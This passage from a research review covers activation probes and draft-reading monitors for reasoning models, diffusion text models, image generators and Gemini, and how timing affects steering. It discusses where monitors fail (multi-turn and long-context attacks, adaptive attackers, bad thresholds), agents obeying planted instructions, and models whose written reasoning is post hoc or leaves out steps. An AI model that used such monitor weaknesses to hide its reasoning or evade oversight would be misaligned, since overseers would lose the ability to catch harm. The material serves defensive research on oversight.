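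On GPQA, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured the difference between the rates at which the probe and the text monitor gained accuracy, with 0 meaning that they improved together. For DeepSeek-R1 the difference was 0.42 on MMLU and 0.01 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS it was 0.44 and 0.23, so even on hard problems the monitor reading its text improved more slowly than the probe reading its activations.

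The gap on MMLU doesn't necessarily mean that the probe beats a good reader, because the researchers asked the monitor only whether the text had indicated an answer and discouraged it from solving the question. A capable monitor could look up or work out many MMLU answers from the question alone, then predict what a capable model would choose. For oversight, it would be fairer to compare the probe with a monitor that is allowed to do this.

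Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95 per cent confident on MMLU kept 97 per cent of the original accuracy and saved 68 per cent of the tokens. On GPQA, a threshold of 80 per cent saved half the tokens with the same loss of accuracy. Most, but not all, of the later reasoning was therefore unnecessary for getting the answer.

Signs of doubt in the text partly indicated whether the model had settled on an answer. On MMLU, the probe's confidence started at 90 per cent or more and stayed there in 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses. Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations appeared in 2 per cent of the steps in these responses and 4.5 per cent of the steps in the rest. They were therefore about twice as common when the answer was in doubt, although the paper's abstract says they occurred almost exclusively then. The researchers found no consistent pattern in whether the activations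 or the text changed first.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* reports a similar mismatch across nine models and seven reasoning benchmarks. Its measure of internal commitment agreed with the arrival of an answer in the text on 61.9 per cent of steps. In 58 per cent of the mismatches, the model kept reasoning after committing.

### Text that settles out of order

Text diffusion models produce drafts that researchers can compare with the final text. Lu (2026), in *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, hid 40 per cent of the tokens in short passages from Wikipedia and had the model LLaDA-8B fill them in over 32 steps. A linear probe's accuracy in identifying a hidden word's part of speech rose from 58 per cent at the start to 60 per cent at the end. Its accuracy rose from 60 to 62 per cent for broad categories of meaning, and from 13 to 16 per cent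 for the exact word.

The coarse properties were easier to read throughout, but this hardly improved as the passage filled in. Sixty per cent of the text was visible from the start, so the surrounding words already constrained what could go in a gap. The comparison also favours coarse properties, because to identify the exact word the probe had to choose among more than 3,400, and a third of the correct ones never appeared in its training data. Lu therefore relies on the order of the results, not the size of the difference.

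Lu also recorded the step after which the predicted word stopped changing. Numbers stopped changing first, after 3.4 steps on average, followed by nouns, verbs, and finally function words and punctuation at about 5. Yet hiding a fifth of the tokens again reduced final accuracy most at steps 15 to 18, by about 11 percentage points. Nearly all of the loss was at the positions Lu had hidden again. A prediction that has stopped changing in an undisturbed run can therefore still go wrong if the model has to make it again, which is a reason to distinguish "stopped changing" from "settled".

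A larger system, Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, usually turns random tokens into text in 12 to 16 steps. Between steps it passes on the current draft and a set of vectors computed from its probabilities for each position. If nobody could read these vectors, they could hide a lot of reasoning, because the longest chain of computation without a readable stage would be 28.6 times as long as in Gemma 4, the comparable autoregressive model.

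Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, found that most of this information is readable. The model did equally well on benchmarks when they removed from the vectors every candidate token with a probability below 3 per cent. Even after the first step, more than 85 per cent of the remaining candidates matched or resembled a word that ended up within ten positions of them. Anyone running the model can print these candidates without using activations or training a probe, but a customer who receives only the finished text can't see them. If the drafts count as readable, the longest hidden chain is only 1.1 times as long as in Gemma 4.

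The drafts show that some properties of a response settle before its wording. When asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, the model predicted after one step that nearly every position beyond 55 would be empty. The final answer was 50 tokens long. When writing code, the model often filled in the main logic before the variable names and comments that come earlier in the program.

An early draft can also be wrong. Engels and colleagues asked a model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to give the answer before the reasoning. At step 3 the draft was split between a one-digit answer and a two-digit one, most often 12. At step 4 the leading answer was 9. Over the next three steps the model filled in the reasoning and changed the answer to 8, which is correct. In other cases a wrong answer became fixed before the reasoning was complete, and the model could not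 easily revise it.

Sometimes the final text leaves out a step that the model needed. In one test, the model had to continue a number sequence but replace any final digit 3 with the word "Gold". It often wrote the 3 first, used it to compute the following numbers, and then replaced it. The 3 was therefore visible in the drafts but not in the finished answer.

In standard tests of whether a monitor can detect what influenced a response, the finished text from DiffusionGemma was about as informative as text from Gemma 4. Long responses may have made detection easier, because DiffusionGemma writes them in blocks, finishing each one before starting the next. The hidden 3 could occur only within a block.

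### What early commitment means for written reasoning

If a model has an answer before it starts to reason, the reasoning may serve to justify that answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, could often predict the final answer from activations at the last token before the reasoning began. According to Jo, they also changed the answer in more than half of cases by steering along the direction they had found, a far stronger effect than Zhang and colleagues obtained. *post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, a forum post about Gemma-2 9B, reports that when experimenters steered the model towards wrong answers, it sometimes invented facts to support them.

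Early commitment alone doesn't prove that the reasoning is fake. A person who already knows the answer to a sum can still write out a correct calculation. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not show that the later text is unfaithful or has no effect. Boppana and colleagues give an example in which the later text clearly mattered. DeepSeek-R1 first answered a question about Python as if it concerned an old version of the language, and the probe's confidence in that answer reached about 90 per cent. The model then wrote about how Python 3 differs, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

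To test whether an answer depends on the reasoning, researchers have to interfere with the reasoning. *Bypassing the Rationale* does this by replacing activations at the reasoning tokens and comparing the loss of accuracy with the loss from similar replacements elsewhere. A much larger loss at the reasoning tokens would show that the answer depends on them, even if a probe could have predicted the answer earlier. The critical windows that Li and colleagues found partway through maths solutions are further evidence that what a model writes can change its final answer.

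Written reasoning seems most useful to an overseer when the model needs it to solve the problem. This gives some hope of catching harmful plans that take many difficult steps, but models need written reasoning for fewer tasks as they improve. A later model may simply recall an answer that today's model has to work out in writing. Among the versions of DeepSeek-R1, the final answer on MMLU could generally be predicted earlier in the larger models.

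Activations could fill part of that gap, but the successful probes in these studies had a short list of possible answers and many labelled examples. The payment system might carry out fraud in a way nobody had thought to list, such as changing an account number, duplicating an invoice or delaying a transfer. None of these experiments tested whether a model commits early to such an action, or whether a probe could recognise it.

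## Can signals read during generation stop harmful output in time?

Most existing monitors target things that are easier to detect than hidden fraud, such as nudity and violence in pictures or chatbot users asking for dangerous help. Researchers have plenty of labelled examples of these. The alternatives to monitoring during generation are to check the prompt beforehand or the finished output afterwards.

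### Three ways to read an unfinished picture

The same prompt can produce a safe or an unsafe picture, depending on the random seed, so a filter that checks only the prompt cannot block one without blocking the other. In *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, Liu, Zhang and Long (2026) generated ten pictures from each of 7,640 prompts on themes such as violence, sex and self-harm. About 54 per cent of the pictures were unsafe, but 90 per cent of the prompts produced at least one unsafe picture.

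The Wukong monitor checks the unfinished picture at step 10 of what is usually a 50-step process. It takes activations from just before the U-Net's last cross-attention layer, which matches positions in the picture to words in the prompt. Wukong reuses that layer's weights but replaces the user's words with seven of its own, including "violence" and "sexual", to measure how strongly each part of the picture matches each unsafe concept. A small trained network converts these measurements into seven probabilities, and the system stops generating the picture if any exceeds 0.5.

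Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWGUARD*, use a rough preview instead. At step 20 of 50, their monitor converts the compressed, half-denoised picture $z$ into an image of 128 by 128 pixels. The generator's own decoder could do this, but it is slow, so they replace it with a linear map,

$$\hat x=Wz+b,$$

which they can fit with as few as 100 examples. They blur the preview to suppress noise and pass it to an image classifier, which they trained first on nearly finished pictures and then on noisier ones. Because the classifier sees ordinary images, it can work with many generators.

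The third monitor is CSTI, from Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*. It compares the two passes of classifier-free guidance. If $H_t^{p}$ and $H_t^{\varnothing}$ are the activations of one block with and without the prompt, CSTI computes

$$D_t=H_t^{p}-H_t^{\varnothing}$$

at steps 5, 10 and 15. The block produces a list of numbers for each position in the picture. For each entry in that list, CSTI keeps only the average difference across all positions and the root mean square, which measures the size of the difference regardless of sign. A linear classifier combines the summaries from all three steps and decides after step 15. Each generator and each type of content needs its own classifier, which the researchers fit with 144 examples of the content and 256 harmless examples.

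### Checking the prompt or the finished picture instead

Liu and colleagues measure accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Wukong scored 0.95 on new prompts from the collection it was trained on, and 0.88 and 0.94 on two other collections. The best prompt filter in the comparison, OpenAI's moderation model, scored 0.78, 0.82 and 0.84 on the same three. On prompts written to evade prompt filters, Wukong scored between 0.83 and 0.92, while no prompt filter scored above 0.65. Some of this lead may come from training, because Wukong had learned from labelled pictures and the moderation model had not.

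Li, Wu and colleagues compared several monitors at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The ranges below cover five generators, including two built on transformers.

| Monitor | What it reads | Unsafe prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Best prompt filter | The prompt | 40–43% |
| IGD | The generator's noise estimate | 76–91% |
| Wukong | U-Net activations and their equivalents | 76–87% |
| CSTI | Difference made by the prompt | 92–96% |

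Even at step 5 alone, CSTI's method caught 88 per cent of prompts for nudity and 85 per cent of prompts for violence. These figures measure how well it detects risky prompts rather than unsafe pictures. CSTI is meant to stop a risky request whether or not the picture would have turned out unsafe, and it subtracts the pass without the prompt, which isolates the prompt's influence. It may therefore mainly be detecting what the prompt asks for. One could test this by fitting an equally simple classifier to the generator's own encoding of the prompt, using the same 400 examples. If that classifier did as well, running 15 denoising steps first would be unnecessary.

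Harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones are a harder test. After training on 200 such prompts, CSTI wrongly flagged 5.3 per cent of new ones with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3 per cent with Stable Diffusion 3.5. The prompt filters flagged 14 to 38 per cent.

FlowGuard is the only one of the three designed to work with a new generator without new safety labels, needing only a new linear map. Yang and colleagues report F1, which combines the share of unsafe pictures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. FlowGuard scored between 0.86 and 0.90 on the five generators it had trained on and between 0.74 and 0.88 on four others. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that flags every picture can also score well. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, such a classifier scored 0.73 and FlowGuard 0.74, although FlowGuard classified about 80 per cent of the pictures correctly,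 compared with about 58 per cent for the other. FlowGuard also missed about a third of the unsafe pictures from two of the unfamiliar generators.

None of the three papers compares its monitor fairly with a check of the finished picture. Liu and colleagues claim in their abstract that their monitor's accuracy is comparable to that of such a check, but say in an appendix that they did not make the comparison. Their labels come mainly from a language model that looked at the finished pictures, so using that model as the final check would give near-perfect results because it would be tested mainly against its own labels. Yang and colleagues ran existing image classifiers on noisy previews from step 20, which those classifiers were never meant to handle. The most useful evidence is that FlowGuard became considerably more accurate as generation progressed, with its F1 rising from about 0.75 in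 the early steps to 0.95 at the end.

The early monitors save time when they stop a picture. Wukong produces a result in about 1.9 seconds, compared with more than ten for generating and checking a finished picture. CSTI cuts the time spent on a stopped picture by 61 to 72 per cent. Yang and colleagues report that their linear map reduces decoding time from 8.1 seconds to 0.2, but Liu and colleagues measured only 0.46 seconds for the full decoder on their own equipment, so that saving depends heavily on the set-up.

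### Probes that read conversations

For text, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's response could have serious consequences (*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, 2025). A high-stakes conversation, such as a request for medical advice or a complaint about dangerous negligence on a building site, need not be harmful. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and the probes read activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers.

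These probes take about a million times less compute to run than a separate language model, because the monitored model has already computed the activations. But at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the best probe caught only 43 per cent of high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model monitor caught 55 per cent. Performance in practice could be worse, because the researchers had removed ambiguous conversations from the test sets. They conclude that neither kind of monitor should act alone where a false alarm directly affects a user, and recommend using probes as a first filter that passes uncertain cases to a check that uses more compute. Adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where a probe would be used substantially improved the probe's performance.

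Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) state in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their findings informed Google DeepMind's successful deployment of probes in the public versions of Gemini. The paper concerns requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to distinguish from legitimate security work, such as when a user asks how a famous break-in worked in order to prevent another.

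The main difficulty was that the probes were trained on short prompts, while real requests to Gemini can be about a million tokens long. If a 50-token harmful request is buried in 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, it contributes only 1/18,000 of the average over the whole prompt, so a probe that averages its scores will almost certainly miss it.

The researchers' solution was to average over only ten tokens at a time and use the highest result. If $v_j$ is the probe's score for token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is the weight it gives that token, then in simplified form

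$$\text{score}=\max_t\ \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}.$$

The surrounding code can no longer dilute the harmful passage. The table shows the effect alongside results from a language model prompted to act as a monitor.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long-context attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on harmless long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
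| Linear probe, simple average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

The new design nearly solved the problem of length but not the problem of conversation type. In a multi-turn attack, the user begins with innocent questions and becomes explicitly malicious only after several exchanges. The selected probe missed about one in four of these attacks, even though its training data included some, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half as many.

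Taking the highest score is also risky because each extra passage is another chance for a false alarm. One rejected design flagged 82 per cent of harmless long prompts. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts avoided this problem and missed only 1.3 per cent of long-context attacks, but training cost 22 times as much.

The probes in this study monitor what users send to Gemini, not what it writes. Kramár and colleagues leave monitoring responses, and deciding when to flag one still in progress, to future work. The deployment therefore shows that activations are useful for screening requests, but it provides no evidence that a monitor can catch a response as it turns harmful. Any such signal can become less useful once a model is optimised against it or users adapt to evade it, and Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do little to reduce the success of attackers who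 adapt.

### When one case in 10,000 is harmful

Because harmful cases are rare, most alarms are false even when a monitor is fairly accurate, but a second check can remove many of them. Suppose a company handles a million cases, of which one in 10,000 is harmful. Its monitor detects 90 per cent of harmful cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones:

| | Harmful cases | Harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
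| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 90 | 9,999 |
| Still flagged after an independent second check | 81 | 100 |
| Still flagged if the second check makes similar mistakes | 81 | 2,000 |

Blocking every user flagged by the first check would punish about 111 innocent people for each guilty one.

The third row adds a second check with the same error rates, applied only to flagged cases. If its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's, 45 per cent of the remaining alarms are correct, which human reviewers can manage. The second check reads only about 10,000 cases instead of a million, so the company can afford to use a large language model for it. However, missed cases rise from 10 to 19.

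Assuming that the two checks make errors independently is optimistic. A question about a famous break-in may trigger both because it looks like an attack at first glance. In the last row, the second check wrongly confirms 20 per cent of the harmless cases that reach it, and only about 4 per cent of the final alarms are correct. The company should therefore test the second check on cases that the first has flagged, not on ordinary traffic.

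The first monitor can also be more sensitive if a flag leads only to another check. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that their probes could work in that role at false-alarm rates of 20 to 40 per cent, because they then catch many more of the high-stakes conversations. Kramár and colleagues' system instead accepts cases with low probe scores, blocks those with high scores, and sends only those in between to a language model. When it sent on about 8 per cent of cases, its overall error was lower than that of either the probe or the language model alone, although the ranges of uncertainty overlapped. But if harm is rare enough, most of the cases it blocks without a second check may be harmless.

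### From a good score to a useful alarm

Turning a probe's score into an alarm requires choosing a threshold and deciding what counts as one case. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows how much can go wrong at this stage. The main experiment used AgentDojo, a set of tasks for agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email. Some tool results contained a planted instruction. Just after the agent received such a result, and before its next action, the monitor read the agent's activations and predicted whether the agent would carry out the instruction.

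One monitor, which averaged activations over the whole text, had an AUROC of 0.92. With a threshold set in advance for a false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instruction.

Suppose, for example, that every harmful case scores just above 92 per cent of the harmless ones. The AUROC is then 0.92. But to keep false alarms down to 5 per cent, the operator must set the threshold above 95 per cent of the harmless cases, and every harmful case is then missed. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that would raise too many false alarms to be usable.

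Repeated checks cause a different problem. If each check has a false-alarm rate $p$ and mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent per check becomes a 40.1 per cent chance of at least one false alarm over ten checks and 64.2 per cent over twenty. Agents may act dozens of times in one task, so a monitor that seems tolerable for a single action may interrupt most harmless tasks.

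The operator also needs enough harmless examples to set a threshold. The most cautious threshold is the highest score among $m$ harmless cases. The chance that more than 5 per cent of future harmless cases would exceed that score is $0.95^m$, which falls below 5 per cent once $m$ reaches 59. By the same calculation, tolerating only one false alarm in 10,000 would require about 30,000 harmless cases. The cases must also be independent, so 59 attempts at the same task are not enough. In a second experiment, with agents that operated customer-management software, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases. The probe's AUROC was 0.87, but 23 cases were too few to justify any threshold, even for a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent.

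A threshold set using enough examples may still not work elsewhere. In AgentDojo, thresholds intended to keep false alarms below 10 per cent produced rates of 18.7 to 20.0 per cent on new tasks. At the stricter setting, every correct alarm came from tasks involving the messaging service Slack, and the overall figures did not show that other tasks had no protection.

Gao's results don't show that activation monitors generally fail. The main experiment used one small model and had two fewer harmful cases than its planned minimum of 40. It also counted ten attempts at a task as a single case, which made the test harsher than most real uses would be. On the high-stakes conversations collected by McKenzie and colleagues, adding activations to a simple text classifier raised the share caught from 38 to 64 per cent at the threshold meant for 5 per cent false alarms. Developers should report how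 many cases a monitor catches at a threshold fixed beforehand, counting cases in the units that will trigger an alarm in practice.

### When an early warning is worth having

A company that generates pictures on its own servers can check each finished picture before the user sees it, so stopping generation at step 10 or 15 prevents no additional harm. It only saves computing, and usually not much. If one request in 100 is unsafe, and the monitor catches 95 per cent of those and saves two thirds of the work on each, stopping them early cuts the company's total computing by about 0.6 per cent. A monitor with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would also refuse one harmless request in 20.

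The company could get most of the benefit by stopping generation early only when the monitor is very confident and checking all other pictures once they are finished. This would save less computing but avoid most of the errors that come from judging a noisy picture. Early monitoring makes more financial sense for a service where unsafe requests are common, or for a large generator such as Z-Image, which took 62 seconds per picture in the CSTI tests.

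An early signal can also be used to rescue a picture instead of rejecting it. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, train a small network to estimate during denoising how unsafe the finished picture will be. A second network then chooses how strongly to intervene, and the system subtracts part of the unsafe content from the noise estimate:

$$\tilde\epsilon_t=\epsilon_t-\kappa a_t d_t.$$

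Here $d_t$ is the unsafe direction, $a_t$ is the chosen strength between 0 and 1, and $\kappa$ limits the size of the change. Han and Lee report that their method produces safer pictures than existing methods, with little loss of quality. For a user with an innocent but ambiguous prompt, this is better than a refusal. But the company could also discard the unsafe picture and try another seed. This would often work, since nearly half of the pictures from Liu and colleagues' deliberately risky prompts were safe.

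Early detection matters more for text because chatbots usually show each word as soon as they write it. By the time a final check has found dangerous instructions, the user may have read them. The company can hold back the whole response until it has been checked, but if a 400-token response takes eight seconds to write, the user has to wait eight seconds to see any of it. Holding back only the latest 50 tokens reduces the delay to one second. The monitor then has 50 tokens in which to recognise the danger, so it doesn't need to predict it from the first word. In many cases, a good probe on the user's request can make even this delay unnecessary, because it classifies the request before the response begins.

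The case for intervening before a run ends is strongest for agents, because some of their actions can't be undone. If the payment system has already sent money to a fraudster, even a perfect review of the completed run comes too late. Reading activations is fast enough to prevent this. In Gao's tests, extracting them caused no measurable delay for a single request and added less than 0.1 per cent to the time for a batch of eight.

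A warning can come before the transfer without coming early in the run. If the company can hold each transfer until a check is complete, it can wait to run the check until the agent has named the recipient and the amount, when more information is available. An earlier warning would save time, because a person could investigate while the agent carried on with harmless work. It would be essential only where the company could not hold the action, such as when an agent has to respond within milliseconds to keep a machine from overheating.

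Checking just before irreversible actions also reduces the number of false alarms. If each check has the 1 per cent false-alarm rate from the base-rate example and mistakes are independent, checking 20 actions in each of a million tasks would wrongly interrupt about 182,000 tasks. Checking only the two irreversible actions in each task would wrongly interrupt about 20,000. But harm can build up through steps that each look reversible, for instance if an agent copies customer records a few at a time into a folder that outsiders can open. No single step would trigger the check, so the company would still need a monitor that follows the whole run.

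## Does choosing the right moment make steering work better?

In image generators, the same kind of edit moved an object when applied early in generation but failed when applied later. If an attribute forms in a short stretch of generation, steering only during that stretch might give the same control as steering throughout, with less damage to the rest of the output. Text diffusion models are well suited to testing this because they fill in a whole text over many steps, and researchers can vary the steering at each step.

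### When topic, sentiment and style take shape

Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, studied two small models with 124 million parameters each, MDLM and SEDD, and two larger ones, LLaDA (8 billion) and Dream (7 billion). They trained sparse autoencoders on each model's activations and looked for features that separate sports news from business news, positive film reviews from negative ones, and formal writing from informal. They ranked each feature $j$ by its effect size,

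$$d_j=\frac{m_j-m'_j}{s_j},$$

where $m_j$ and $m'_j$ are its average activations on the two kinds of text and $s_j$ is their typical spread (the square root of the average of the two variances).

They then had the models generate text, kept the samples in which a classifier clearly recognised the attribute, and divided each run into eight blocks of steps. The share of an attribute's growth that falls in block $b$ is

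$$f_b=\frac{\max(0,\ \bar h_{\text{end of }b}-\bar h_{\text{start of }b})}{\sum_{b'}\max(0,\ \bar h_{\text{end of }b'}-\bar h_{\text{start of }b'})},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation of the attribute's features.

At the deepest layer examined, the first block accounted for 71 per cent of the growth in topic features in MDLM and 75 per cent in SEDD. MDLM's topic features reached half of their growth by step 22 of 1,024, and its sentiment features by step 232. The early growth of topic features fits the theory of critical windows, but the order in which features develop varies between models. In LLaDA, about 72 per cent of the growth in sentiment came in the first block, compared with 27 to 35 per cent for topic and style.

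Dream showed no growth in the first six blocks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to its origin as an autoregressive model, but the sampling schedule could also explain it. They gave Dream 256 steps to fill 64 positions. If the sampler divides the remaining positions by the remaining steps and rounds down, it fills nothing until 64 steps are left, which is when the last two blocks begin. Until then the network would receive the same row of hidden tokens at every step, so its activations should not change.

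The researchers say that an attribute "commits" when its features grow. This is a looser test than requiring the attribute to settle, and a feature may grow only because it is responding to words already written. In MDLM, topic features were more active at hidden positions than at visible ones early in the run, which suggests that the model represented the topic before writing the words for it. Sentiment features at one of the shallower layers were active mainly on words the model had already written.

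### Steering hardest while an attribute is forming

Uniform steering adds the same amount to the chosen features at every step. The adaptive schedule multiplies that amount by a weight for each block,

$$w_b=\frac{f_b}{\max_{b'}f_{b'}}.$$

If 71 per cent of the growth comes in the first block and the rest is spread evenly over the other seven, the first block gets the full strength and each of the others gets about 6 per cent of that strength.

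A simple model of costs and benefits shows why this might help. Suppose that steering with strength $\alpha_t$ at step $t$ shifts the attribute by $s_t\alpha_t$ and damages the text by $\tfrac12 c_t\alpha_t^2$. For a fixed amount of total damage, the largest shift comes from setting $\alpha_t$ in proportion to $s_t/c_t$. If $E^\star$ is that shift, $E_{\text{unif}}$ is the shift from uniform steering with the same damage, and $C$ is the sum of all the $c_t$, then

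$$\frac{E^\star}{E_{\text{unif}}}=\frac{\sqrt{C\,\sum_t s_t^2/c_t}}{\sum_t s_t}.$$

If steering does the same damage in every block and its benefit follows the 71 per cent profile, the ratio is about 2. The best schedule would then double the effect for the same damage, or produce the same effect with a quarter of the damage. If the benefit were also the same in every block, the ratio would be 1 and timing would make no difference.

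The formula holds only for small changes. The schedule also relies on the assumption that an attribute responds most to steering when its features are growing fastest. Zhou and colleagues call the conditions for this plausible but have not formally verified them.

They compared the schedules on texts steered towards positive sentiment, sport, and a more formal or informal style. In the table, control is a classifier's average confidence that a text has the intended attribute, and fluency is a language model's rating of the text from 1 (gibberish) to 5.

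| Model | Control, uniform | Control, adaptive | Fluency, unsteered | Fluency, uniform | Fluency, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 89.5% | 89.1% | 2.32 | 2.06 | 2.15 |
| SEDD | 97.7% | 89.1% | 2.23 | 2.00 | 2.17 |
| LLaDA | 95.0% | 84.8% | 3.56 | 2.56 | 2.97 |
| Dream | 99.5% | 98.8% | 3.75 | 2.05 | 2.21 |

The adaptive schedule's clearest benefit was in MDLM, where it gave about the same control as uniform steering but raised perplexity less. Perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, rose from 46 without steering to 60 with the adaptive schedule and 86 with uniform steering. In SEDD and LLaDA, the adaptive schedule gave better text but less control. For each method, the researchers picked the strength, from 1 to 20, that gave the most control within a limit on quality. The adaptive schedule sometimes reached 20 before it reached that limit,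 so a stronger setting might have recovered some of the lost control, with some loss of quality.

Comparisons at equal control avoid this problem. The adaptive schedule produced better text in 82 per cent of these cases, but at equal quality it gave more control in only 47 per cent. Ties may explain part of the discrepancy, because every schedule gets close to full control on easy attributes. The results therefore support the claim that good timing reduces the damage from steering, but not that it gives a user more control.

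Extra tuning probably doesn't explain the gain. The researchers tried the same 20 strengths for every schedule, and the weights came from activations recorded without steering. The adaptive schedule also needed less tuning. When they used one strength for all seven tasks, which included steering two or three attributes at once, the adaptive schedule lost an average of 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points of control, depending on the model, while uniform steering lost 1.4 to 9.2.

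### Better timing, or just less steering?

At the same nominal strength, the adaptive schedule matched or beat uniform steering on quality in 97.5 per cent of comparisons. This is weak evidence that the timing helped. The adaptive schedule's weights never exceed 1, so it never steers harder than the uniform one and usually steers far less. With the 71 per cent profile, it applies about 18 per cent as much steering in total. Any schedule that cut the total so sharply would probably reduce quality less, even if it steered at the wrong moments.

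The same problem affects the researchers' test of their theory, which predicts that attributes whose growth is more concentrated will gain more from the adaptive schedule. They measured the gain at equal nominal strength, where a more concentrated profile also means less steering. In three of the four models, the three attributes came out in exactly the predicted order, and chance would produce a match this good overall only about 0.7 per cent of the time. But this result also depends on how quality is measured. The researchers used perplexity for three models and fluency for LLaDA, where repetitive text made perplexity misleading. Using their fluency scores for all four models raises the probability of such a good match by chance to about 6 per cent.

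One baseline steers at constant strength, but only during the shortest run of blocks that contains 80 per cent of an attribute's growth. At equal control, this method produced better text than uniform steering in 66.5 per cent of comparisons, and the adaptive schedule beat it in 71.5 per cent. Restricting steering to a window and varying its strength both seem to help.

Comparing the window with the adaptive schedule can't show whether the measured profile picks the right moments, because both use it. An ablation could test this by assigning the same eight weights to the wrong blocks and comparing the results at equal control. If the misplaced schedule did much worse, the benefit would come from timing, but if it did as well, the benefit would come from concentrating the steering, regardless of when it happened.

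### Choosing which words become permanent

At each step, a masked diffusion model's sampler makes only some of the predicted words permanent. *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation* (Aigueperse, Buurmeijer and colleagues, 2026) steers the output by changing which predictions the sampler keeps and how many it keeps per step, without altering the network's predictions themselves.

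The usual sampler keeps the prediction with the highest confidence. Their version also asks how much each word contributes to a target, such as negative sentiment in a product review. It fills every hidden position with the current prediction, has a classifier $S$ score the draft, deletes one predicted word at a time, and records how far the score falls:

$$\Delta_i=S(\text{draft})-S(\text{draft without word }i).$$

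After rescaling these contributions to run from 0 to 1 (written $\bar\Delta_i$), the sampler ranks the positions by

$$r_i=\lambda q_i+(1-\lambda)\bar\Delta_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the model's confidence and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. Suppose the model predicts "the" in one place with confidence 0.95 and "flimsy" in another with confidence 0.70, and "flimsy" contributes most to the negative score while "the" contributes nothing. The usual sampler keeps "the". With $\lambda=0.75$, "the" scores 0.71 and "flimsy" scores 0.775, so the sampler keeps "flimsy", and every later prediction has to fit a review that contains it.

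The researchers tested this on 300 review prompts with LLaDA, without changing its activations. Each run wrote 60 tokens in 60 steps.

| Rule for choosing the next word | Negative sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only ($\lambda=1$) | 0.35 | 9.5 |
| Mostly confidence ($\lambda=0.75$) | 0.53 | 10.5 |
| Equal weights ($\lambda=0.5$) | 0.63 | 10.6 |
| Contribution only ($\lambda=0$) | 0.70 | 12.5 |
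| Random order | 0.41 | 13.1 |

The random order serves as a control because it also departs from the usual rule. It barely changed the sentiment and harmed the text most, so the gain depends on which words the sampler fixes first. The classifier that guided the sampler also produced these scores, but an independent sentiment classifier ranked the settings the same way.

The method also works for goals that no single steering vector could represent. When the target was a summary that follows logically from a particular conversation, equal weighting raised the average score from 0.31 to 0.54, while perplexity rose from 22.5 to 26.6.

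The scoring made generation 49 per cent slower. An alternative is to spend the same time generating extra texts and keep the one with the best classifier score. In three of four settings, this did worse than the $\lambda=0.75$ rule on both target score and perplexity, though in one of the three the differences were tiny (0.515 against 0.52 for target score, and 7.95 against 7.8 for perplexity). In the fourth, it matched the rule's target score but had higher perplexity.

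The second control is the pace. The sampler keeps one, two or three words per step, depending on how the draft compares with earlier runs at a similar stage. If $\hat s$ is the draft's percentile on the target and $\hat h$ its percentile on confidence, the number of words is

$$u=\min\bigl(1+\lfloor 3z\rfloor,\ 3\bigr),\qquad z=(1-\lambda)\hat s+\lambda\hat h,$$

or fewer if fewer positions remain. With $\lambda=0$, the sampler moves quickly while the draft is on target, before later steps can change it, and slows down when the draft is off target.

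Aigueperse and colleagues compared this with a schedule that varies the pace at random but takes the same number of steps on average. On the review task, the random schedule scored about 0.37 for negative sentiment at a perplexity of 17.1. Pacing by the target alone scored 0.51 at 18.7, and pacing by an equal mixture scored 0.39 at 15.6, slightly better than random on both measures. Because the average pace is the same, these differences come from when the sampler moves fast. The comparison of steering schedules needs a similar control.

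But most of the gains on one measure came with a loss on the other. Adaptive pacing was better on both measures in only six of 45 comparisons across 15 settings. The researchers call every result "competitive", meaning only that it was never worse on both measures at once. They also used only one strength of activation steering in each setting, so they can't say whether steering harder would work as well as changing the order or the pace.

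This kind of control needs the draft, a classifier and access to the sampler, but no reading of activations. It is good evidence that the order in which content becomes permanent affects the result, but it doesn't support the claim that using this effect requires looking inside the network.

### Evidence that arrives too late

People usually set the goal of steering before generation starts, but an overseer may learn something only partway through. Liao and Li (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the State*, tested whether a text diffusion model can still use new evidence after it has begun to fill in its reasoning and answer. They reserved a slot for evidence ahead of the reasoning in the text and filled it at a chosen step out of 32.

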